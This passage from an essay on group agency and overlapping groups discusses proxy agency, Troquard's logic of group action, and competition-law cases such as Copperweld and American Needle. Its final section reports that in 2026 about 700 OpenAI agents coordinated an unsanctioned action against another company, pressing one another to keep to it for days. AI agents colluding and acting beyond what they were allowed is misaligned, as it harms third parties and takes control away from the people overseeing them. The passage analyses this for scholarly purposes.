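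The fund's incentives can fully explain such a vote. The buyer may still have goals of its own, but an observer who looked only at the buyer's interests would predict the wrong decision.

### The coal lawsuit

In a case now before an American court, Texas and ten other states allege that the large investors BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street used their shares in competing coal companies to press those companies to produce less. The states sued in November 2024. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, they cited the firms' votes as shareholders and their membership of climate initiatives as evidence of an illegal agreement.

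Claims Journal (2025) reports that Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the claims proceed in August 2025. At that stage, the states only had to make a plausible case. Kernodle pointed to dozens of examples, including votes against directors of coal companies that hadn't disclosed enough about climate risks. The circumstantial evidence of an agreement included the three firms joining a climate initiative at around the same time.

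Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting it had broken the law. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and, for five years, not to try to direct the companies whose shares it manages. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) lists promises not to nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or threaten to sell shares in order to influence a company. These promises should lower Vanguard's γ in the formula while leaving its holdings unchanged. γ needn't fall to zero, because Vanguard still votes, and managers may still think about what a large shareholder would want.

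BlackRock and State Street are still defending the case, arguing that too many other markets and companies stand between their investments and household electricity prices (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). In November, the judge narrowed the suit but kept the claims that Iowa and Nebraska had brought on behalf of residents who buy electricity (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*). *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Democrats are about to take over as attorneys general in several states, including Texas and Iowa, and that observers think this could doom the case.

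Even a verdict for the states wouldn't confirm the theory of common ownership. In that theory, Red charges more because its managers know who owns it, and no pressure or agreement is needed. The states allege both, with a motive that has little to do with profiting from higher coal prices. Kernodle mentioned the investors' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change". If the three firms did adopt a common plan, they might have had a shared intention in Bratman's sense, but that wouldn't be enough to make them one agent. The law has its own tests for what counts as a single actor.

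### One person in two groups

A shareholder can own part of two firms without doing anything in either, but Ada has to choose how to behave in each of her groups, and she may behave differently in each. In *Living in Two Neighborhoods* (2013), Armin Falk, Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter tested whether people do this.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell how much groups influence their members. If the nurses on one ward all work hard, they may be copying each other, hard-working nurses may have chosen that ward, or the ward may have better equipment. Falk and colleagues put each subject into two groups at once. They assigned people at random and gave both groups the same rules, so the groups differed only in their other members. If a subject behaved differently in her two groups, neither her character nor the rules could explain it.

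The subjects played two kinds of game. One was a coordination game, like Ada and Ben's choice between a strike and an overtime ban, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. A subject who acts differently in her two groups may simply be earning as much as she can in each.

The other was a public goods game, in which members can keep their money or put it into a common fund that benefits everybody. Suppose each pound in the fund pays 60p to each of three members. The group receives £1.80 in total, but whoever put the pound in gets back only 60p. Someone who cares only about money should therefore contribute nothing to either group, whatever the others do. Yet in both kinds of game, most subjects based their decisions in each group on what that group's other members did, so the same person could be generous in one group and mean in the other at the same time.

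This is good evidence that a person's behaviour in one group doesn't always predict her behaviour in another. It supports the suggestion that a causal model should give Ada a separate decision for each role. But it isn't evidence about group agency, because the groups had no procedures or judgments of their own, and each subject was reacting to a few other people.

It also leaves out the hardest part of Ada's position, which is that she has to disappoint one group to satisfy the other when she decides whether to tell Ben about the closed session. Subjects never had to do this, because they made a separate decision for each group.

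### Groups against groups

The hospital and the union might get on better if two individuals could settle the pay dispute for themselves. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Tim Wildschut, Brad Pinter and colleagues combined 130 comparisons of how individuals treat each other and how groups treat each other. All involved situations, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Groups were generally more competitive with each other than individuals were.

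Wildschut and colleagues trace the difference to fear and greed. People expect a group to take advantage of them more than they expect it of an individual, and members of a group can encourage one another to seek a bigger share. The difference was larger when the two sides' interests conflicted sharply and when participants could communicate freely. It was smaller when the experimenters set the opponent to answer cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition.

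The difference was also larger when members decided together than when each decided separately. This bears on group agency more directly than anything in Falk's experiment. If people facing the same choice behave differently when they decide as a group, then, as List and Pettit would expect, we can't predict the group's behaviour just from how its members would behave alone.

Moen could answer that the members themselves had changed. Someone may feel less ashamed of cheating a partner when two colleagues have agreed to it, and the group's choice is still the sum of its members' motives in that new situation. The experiments also give little evidence about whether a group has consistent goals that last beyond the session. They show that deciding together can change behaviour, which is necessary for the kind of autonomy List and Pettit describe but not enough for agency.

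Applying this result to overlapping groups takes some guesswork, because the comparisons were between opposing sides, and Ada is on more than one. If fear makes groups competitive, a member whom both sides trust could reduce that fear by telling each side what the other intends. But once Ben suspects that Ada is working for the council, her presence may make him more fearful. The finding about opponents who reciprocate is more encouraging for the hospital and the union, because they face each other every spring and each can respond to what the other did the year before.

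### Divisions that cut across one another

Political scientists have long suspected that a society is more peaceful when its divisions cut across one another. Suppose half of a country's people live in the north and half in the south, and half are rich and half poor. If all the northerners are rich and all the southerners are poor, the two divisions reinforce each other. If half of each region is rich, the divisions cut across each other, and a poor northerner shares a region with rich northerners and poverty with poor southerners.

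In *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War* (2012), Joshua Gubler and Joel Selway tested this idea with data on more than 100 countries. They measured how far ethnic divisions cut across divisions of class, region and religion. On average, civil war was nearly twelve times less likely to break out in societies where ethnic divisions cut across all three.

One explanation is that rebel leaders find it harder to recruit when divisions cut across each other. A leader who calls on southerners to fight the north has to persuade some of them to attack people who share their religion or economic interests. Where the divisions coincide, southerners may have several grievances against the same people, and they probably live close enough together to organise.

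The comparison can't prove that cross-cutting divisions prevent war. People don't end up in religions and regions at random, and a long peace may itself encourage them to move, marry and do business across ethnic lines. Civil wars are also rare, so "twelve times less likely" can mean a fairly small difference in the chance of a war starting in any one year.

Gubler and Selway's result concerns the incentives of the people leaders try to recruit, not whether ethnic groups are agents. An ethnic group or a social class usually has no procedure for forming judgments, though a party or an army that recruits from it may well have one. The overlaps they studied are also between very large categories, in which most people never meet. In Ada's town, only a few people have a role in both the union and the council, and if they resigned, the overlap would disappear almost at once. A society with cross-cutting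 divisions has millions of people with ties to both sides, and no single leader can easily remove that overlap.

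## Deciding whose act it was

Suppose the nurses plan to strike on Monday. On Friday evening, Ada leaves the town hall and tells reporters that the strike is off, and on Monday everyone turns up for work. It was the union's strike, so perhaps the union called it off. But Ada had spent the afternoon with her fellow councillors, who promised the hospital enough money for a small raise, so perhaps the council ended the strike by paying for it. The hospital's managers helped by agreeing to pass the money on. Or Ada may have acted alone, without asking anybody. Nurses who wanted to strike will want to know whom to blame, and the managers need to know whether Ada's words commit the union to anything.

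### Speaking for a group

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how one person's act can count as the act of a group. For example, a company files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the right papers. In the simplest case, a group chooses a spokesperson and gives her a message. The group has announced something only if she delivers that message and her audience can recognise that she is speaking as its spokesperson. This is because an announcement involves both the group and its audience, and both have to accept the arrangement.

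When a speaker has several roles, her audience may well mistake which one she is speaking in. Suppose the union has authorised Ada to call off the strike, but she is standing on the steps of the town hall and the reporters know her as a councillor. They may think she is telling them what the council expects to happen. If they do, then on Ludwig's account the union hasn't announced anything. Ada can correct this by saying that she speaks for the union, but saying so wouldn't give her the authority if the union hadn't.

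Suppose the union left the decision to Ada and everyone knows that she is speaking as its negotiator. If she calls off the strike, the union has called it off, even if she did so mainly for the council's sake, because she was worried about the town's budget. So Tuomela's distinction between acting for a group's reasons and acting for other reasons doesn't settle whose announcement it was.

One statement can also belong to two groups. If the union and the council both authorise Ada to announce the deal, and the reporters know this, both groups have announced it. Shared decisions were a problem for the causal models because those models have to predict what would happen if somebody changed one group's decision but not the other's. Shared announcements don't raise this problem, because whose announcement it was depends only on which commitments it created.

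A group often lets its proxy decide what to do. In one of Ludwig's examples, a club lets its president hire office staff, and the president hires John Smith and Mary Jones. The club has hired them, although its members intended only that the club should have staff and never shared an intention to hire those two people. Similarly, if the nurses told Ada to settle the dispute as she thought best, their union may call off its strike before they know about it.

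The group needn't choose its own proxy. Suppose the council has the right to fill one seat on the hospital's board and gives it to Ada. Her acts on the board can still count as the hospital's, provided the people who make up the hospital accept the arrangement. Ludwig gives a similar example, the US Office of Management and Budget, whose head the President nominates and the Senate confirms. He contrasts this with a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's property. The guardian acts in the child's name, but we don't say that the child has bought or sold anything, because the child never authorised the guardian.

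Ludwig thinks all this requires only individual agents who accept one another's roles. Anyone who joins the union accepts its structure, perhaps without knowing the details, and so helps to give its negotiators their authority. So all the members are among the agents of what the union does. This has a strange result when groups overlap. If the union sues the council, Ada is among the agents suing a body she belongs to. Ludwig can reply that the same words don't always apply to both a group and its members. For example, citizens are among the agents of the laws their representatives make, but they don't vote on those laws.

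His account also makes Ben one of the agents who called off the strike, even if Ben argued against settling. It would be unfair to blame Ben as much as Ada. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) discusses cases such as a jury that delivers its verdict through a foreperson, and examines the proxy's responsibility separately from that of the people behind the proxy. We can therefore say that the union called off its strike and still hold Ada mainly responsible.

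### Who brought it about

Logicians have developed languages for saying who brought about a result. In the older ones, when a group does something, either every larger group that contains it is also responsible or none is. Nicolas Troquard's *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* gives two examples that fit neither rule. It may be wrong to hold any one gangster responsible for what a gang did, though the gang or some part of it is responsible. Likewise, perhaps no partner in a space programme deserves all the credit, though the consortium or some part of it does.

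Suppose three members of a gang rob a bank on the orders of its boss. If responsibility always passes to larger groups, gangsters who were asleep at the time share responsibility for the robbery. Likewise, a partner in the consortium that built nothing would share the credit for the rocket. But if responsibility never passes to larger groups, we can't say that both the three members and the gang robbed the bank.

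Troquard looks instead at who helped whom. Let Eᵢφ mean that agent i brings about φ, and Aⱼφ that agent j tries to bring it about. Then i *successfully assists* j in achieving φ when

Eᵢ(Aⱼφ → φ) ∧ Aⱼφ.

An agent i successfully assists j in bringing about φ when i ensures that φ happens if j tries, and j does try. For example, Ben writes to the nurses asking them to work on Monday, and Ada persuades the branch officers not to object. If the nurses come in, Ada has successfully assisted Ben, though perhaps neither could have kept the wards open alone.

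Troquard tests this on Charles Schulz's comic strip *Peanuts*, in which Lucy promises to hold a football for Charlie Brown to kick. He always tries and misses, usually because she pulls the ball away. Lucy hasn't made it the case that Charlie will kick the ball if he tries, so she hasn't successfully assisted him. In a 1952 strip, she fails without malice because she holds the ball too tightly. The definition depends on the result, so we don't need to know what Lucy intended.

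Troquard extends the account from helpers to groups by drawing arrows between smaller groups inside the whole group. Each arrow runs from a helping group to the group it helps, and every member of the whole group must belong to at least one of these smaller groups. No arrow may start or end at the whole group, because the aim is to explain what the whole does by what its parts do. Whoever uses the logic decides which patterns of arrows to permit. The whole group brings about φ if, in at least one permitted pattern, the group at the start of each arrow successfully helps the group at its end to achieve φ.

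His main example is three people lifting a piano. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla lift one onto the stage for the union's Christmas party. The only permitted pattern has an arrow from each person to the other two. Number them 1, 2 and 3, and let p mean that the piano goes up. The three of them lift it exactly when

E₁(A₂p ∧ A₃p → p) ∧ E₂(A₁p ∧ A₃p → p) ∧ E₃(A₁p ∧ A₂p → p) ∧ A₁p ∧ A₂p ∧ A₃p.

All three try, and each makes it the case that the piano goes up if the other two try. Now suppose Ada and Ben are strong enough to lift it by themselves and Carla only rests a hand on the lid. It seems wrong to say that Carla makes it the case that the piano goes up if Ada and Ben try, because it would have gone up anyway. The formula is then false for the three, but Ada and Ben can still have lifted the piano as a pair. A group that also includes the town's bakers didn't lift it either, as long as the bakers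 neither tried nor helped.

We can use the logic to work out which groups acted once we know what the individuals did. But its axioms barely constrain when one person brings something about, so we first have to decide for ourselves whether Carla's hand made a difference.

Permitting every pattern of arrows that meets the basic requirements has an unexpected consequence for overlapping groups. Suppose Ada and Ben, as the union, ended the strike, and so did Ada and Omar, as the council. If we combine the two sets of arrows, each of the three people belongs to a group that gave or received help, so the three together also ended it. The same would be true of two pairs of strangers who ended it independently. We could exclude the strangers by requiring the arrows to connect all the members, but this wouldn't separate the union from the council, because their arrows meet at Ada.

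This does little harm if we only want to give everyone credit, but it matters more if a court has to fine somebody, since three groups now count as having ended the strike. Troquard also identifies a group with the set of its members, so the logic can't distinguish the pay committee from the strike-fund committee, and it doesn't tie Ada's trying to any of her roles. The logic suits acts like moving a piano better than acts like making an announcement. On Friday, the union alone may have *called off* the strike, while the union and the council together *prevented* it.

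### When courts have to count the actors

Under American competition law, whether conduct is legal can depend on how many actors are involved. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require at least two actors. Section 2 covers single firms, but only when they monopolise a market or threaten to. If Red and Blue, the two bus companies, agree on their fares, they risk serious penalties under section 1, but a single company can set the fares for two of its own routes without breaching that section.

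In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether Copperweld could conspire with Regal, its wholly owned subsidiary. David Grohne, a former manager of Regal, had set up a rival firm to make steel tubing. Copperweld sent his supplier a warning letter, and the supplier cancelled his order for a mill. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired and awarded damages, which the court trebled to about $7.5 million. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because it regarded Copperweld and Regal as a single actor.

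Grohne was in a position similar to Ada's. While he built up his new firm, he was still an officer of Lear Siegler, which had sold Regal to Copperweld and promised not to compete with it. Copperweld's own lawyer advised that this promise didn't bind Grohne. The promise covered only Lear Siegler's own business, and the new firm was Grohne's.

According to the Court, an agreement between competitors is dangerous because it removes some of the "independent centers of decisionmaking" on which competition depends. When the officers of one firm agree on a plan, or a division carries out head office's policy, no separate centres are lost, because there were none. The Court compared a parent and its subsidiary to a team of horses with a single driver. The jury had considered whether Regal had its own staff, clients and bank accounts, and how freely it could set policy. The Court thought these details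 mattered little, because Copperweld could take full control whenever Regal failed to serve its interests.

The Court was concerned with whether Regal was *independent* of another agent, not with whether Regal was itself an agent. Regal may have had its own managers, information and plans, and so could have met List's conditions. A parent and its subsidiary can be two group agents and still be one actor for this purpose, just as an employee is an agent but usually can't conspire with her employer.

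In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the league's claim to be one actor. The league's 32 teams have separate owners. Each team managed its own trademarks until 1963, when the teams set up a joint company to license them (Lindsay, 2019, *American Needle Ten Years Later*). The joint company later gave one manufacturer the exclusive right to make hats with the teams' logos, and American Needle, which had lost its own licence, sued. The league replied that it had made a single decision about its own business.

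All nine justices disagreed. Justice Stevens, who had dissented in *Copperweld*, wrote their opinion and applied the majority's test from that case. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Limits Antitrust Immunity for Joint Conduct in Action Against NFL* (2010) reports that the key question was whether the agreement joined separate decision-makers pursuing separate economic interests. Constantine Cannon's *American Needle Scores Touchdown Against NFL In Supreme Court* quotes the Court's observation that the teams compete for fans, players and managers as well as on the field. Two teams may also compete to supply trademarks to a company that makes hats.

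The teams have to cooperate to play at all, but the Court didn't think this made them one actor. It observed that a nut is useless without a bolt, yet a nut manufacturer and a bolt manufacturer that make an agreement are still two firms. The ruling left open whether the licence was legal, and the lower courts had to examine whether the agreement was reasonable.

The US government had suggested a test that depends more on the matter in question. According to Pillsbury's *In American Needle v. NFL, Supreme Court Holds That NFL Joint*, it argued that organisations can't conspire over a part of their business that they have effectively merged, as long as the agreement doesn't significantly affect competition outside that part. The Court found it unnecessary to adopt this test. Under such a test, the hospital and the union could be one actor on some matters and two on others. Their joint request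 to the council each autumn probably wouldn't make them one actor, because each could still drop out and make its own request.

The Court also recognised in *American Needle* that people inside a single firm can count as separate actors when they act on interests separate from the firm's. Ada does this when she votes against the union's premises for the council's sake. Part of what happens in the pay committee is a deal between two groups, even though the committee may look like one body reaching a decision.

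### Several owners, several units

*Copperweld* covers only complete ownership. The Court left open what happens when a parent owns part of another company, but it discussed an earlier case, *Timken Roller Bearing v. United States* (1951). Timken, an American firm, owned 30 per cent of one foreign company and 50 per cent of another. A man named Dewar owned 24 per cent of the first and 50 per cent of the second. Timken apparently needed Dewar's agreement to direct them, so the three companies were not under one party's control. For the same reason, a pension fund that owned a fifth of Red and a fifth of Blue would hardly turn them into one actor. Common ownership may make Red care about Blue's profits, but the fund can't take control of either company at will.

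The European Union's competition law applies to "undertakings", economic units that may each consist of several companies. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary is presumed to have decisive influence over it, unless the parent can show otherwise. The Commission can then fine the parent for a cartel that the subsidiary joined. In the American cases, judges use the idea of a single actor to decide whether there was a conspiracy, while European judges also use it to decide who is liable for the fine.

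Two of the European cases involve something close to overlapping groups. In *Du Pont* (2013), two companies each owned half of a joint venture that had taken part in a cartel. The Court of Justice held that the venture and both its owners could form a single undertaking if each owner had actually exercised decisive influence over the venture, but only for deciding who was liable. The owners thus became part of one unit through the company they shared, much as self-sustaining systems merge when they share a process. Because the ruling was limited to liability, it did not make them one unit in their other activities.

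In *Sumal* (2021), a Spanish firm sought damages from a subsidiary of the truck maker Daimler for a cartel in which Daimler had taken part. The Court of Justice allowed such claims if the subsidiary and the parent belong to the same economic unit and the subsidiary's business has a specific link to the cartel. It also said that one parent can belong to several economic units, each made up of the parent and different subsidiaries, depending on the business in question. The court therefore accepts that units can overlap, and it avoids much of the confusion by asking only which unit a company belongs to for a given business.

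### Independence and agency

The table compares two ways of counting. The first counts bodies that have their own procedures for reaching decisions, roughly where List and Pettit would begin. The second counts independent centres of decision, as American courts do. The last two rows apply the legal test to groups it wasn't made for.

| | Bodies with their own procedures | Independent centres of decision |
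|---|---|---|
| Copperweld and Regal | Two | One |
| Two football teams licensing their logos | Two, plus the joint company | Two |
| The union and the council | Two | Two |
| The pay committee and the strike-fund committee | Two | Probably one, since both serve the union |

Ada's membership of both the union and the council doesn't make them one centre, because she controls neither. It would be less clear whether they were separate if most of the councillors were also the union's negotiators, because the same few people could steer both groups even though neither group owned the other.

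Rovane's is perhaps the philosophical account closest to the legal test, because she also looks for a single point of view behind what several people do. But she requires people to commit themselves to unity and work at it, while the American Court requires only that somebody could impose it. Regal's managers might disagree with Copperweld for years, and the Court would still treat the two companies as one actor as long as Copperweld could overrule them.

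One can also doubt that judges discover anything about agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a dispute between the philosophers Peter French and Manuel Velasquez. French held that a company's organisation chart and decision rules combine the acts of individuals into a decision of the company's own. Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members. In his view, a company has intentions only in an "as if" sense, and lawmakers often just declare that people are to treat it as if it had them.

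The competition cases give Velasquez some support, because the judges chose a test that suits the purposes of competition law and might count agents differently in a case about taxes or injuries. But an arbitrary declaration wouldn't need evidence, and these judges look at who owns whom, who can overrule whom and who competes with whom, which are facts that don't depend on what the judges declare.

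### Minds of groups and minds of members

People outside courtrooms also decide whether to credit an act to a group or to its members, and may do so without any explicit test. In *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* (2012), the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young studied how much mind, meaning the ability to think, plan and have intentions, people ascribe to groups such as companies and to their individual members. They found that the more mind people ascribed to a group, the less they ascribed to its members. People also judged groups to which they ascribed more mind to be more cohesive and more responsible for what they did together.

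None of the theories of group agency requires such a trade-off. On List and Pettit's account, a union can have views of its own only because its members think carefully about the questions they face. When Ada votes on whether the hospital can afford six per cent, she doesn't think any less because the union will reach a conclusion too. The finding is about what people ascribe to groups, so it isn't evidence of which groups have minds. It does suggest that saying "the union called off the strike" may lead people to overlook how much Ada decided.

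The main finding leaves open how the trade-off would work when groups overlap. Ada is a member of both the union and the council. If people come to see the union as having a strong mind of its own, they might see less of a mind in Ada the negotiator but as much as before in Ada the councillor, or they might see less of a mind in her in both roles. Researchers could test this by describing the same person to some people as a member of one group and to others as a member of both.

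### Hundreds of AI agents

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate joined an unsanctioned action against another company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could coordinate, so they were a coalition. It is harder to say whether they were also a group agent.

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, finds more organisation among them than a crowd would have. The agents developed shared conventions and took on different roles. When some coordinators disappeared, their projects continued under others, which is the sort of persistence Pettit looks for in a corporation. Agents also treated what the collective wanted as a reason to act. One wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, and when it later tried to delay, another agent reminded it of its commitment.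 Marta makes much the same demand when José stops on the way to the bank. Grinbaum cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully report what caused its behaviour.

However, the collective had changing membership, unclear boundaries and no unified decision procedure, so Grinbaum concludes that it had less than corporate agency. If half the agents had wanted to stop and half to go on, no rule would have determined what the collective thought, and List and Pettit regard such a rule as essential. Fourie also cites the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued that a random collection of people can't be morally responsible as a group but that a collective with a decision procedure can.

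Ludwig's account leads to a similar answer. Some agents handed out many tasks, but no general arrangement allowed one of them to commit all the others. Even the best-known coordinator wasn't the main agent behind the action. An agent could speak for those who had agreed to follow it, but not for all 1,200.

Troquard's problem also arises here. If every larger group does whatever a smaller group inside it does, then all 1,200 agents carried out the action, including about 500 who didn't take part. If no larger group does, those 500 can't share responsibility for what the 700 did, even if some of them helped. On Troquard's account, the 500 count only if they gave or received successful help toward the same result. To check this, somebody would have to trace who helped whom through more than 70,000 messages and files.

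The legal test was made for firms. Applied here, it could give the strange answer that OpenAI was the only actor, because it ran the agents as a driver runs Copperweld's horses. But the Court could treat Copperweld and Regal as one because they shared a purpose and Copperweld could take control at any moment. OpenAI hadn't sanctioned what the agents did, and they kept at it for days. It is also unclear whether the agents were 700 independent centres of decision, since many of them ran on the same models and probably reasoned alike.

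The most defensible description is a coalition in which many members had made commitments to one another, but which had no means of forming judgments as a whole. An interpretivist might call the coalition an agent in its own right if ascribing a single goal to it reliably predicted what its members and newcomers would do. But the individual agents had similar tasks and training, so their own goals might have predicted the same behaviour.

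News reports quickly gave the collective a character, calling it a "swarm" or a "hive mind". Grinbaum thinks people need such stories to make sense of a record too large for anyone to read. He also warns that once the collective is blamed, the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents may face less scrutiny. Waytz and Young's trade-off concerned the members of a group, and most of these people did not belong to the collective. If the trade-off extends to them, calling the agents a hive mind could make it easier to overlook decisions that people at OpenAI made before any of the agents started work.
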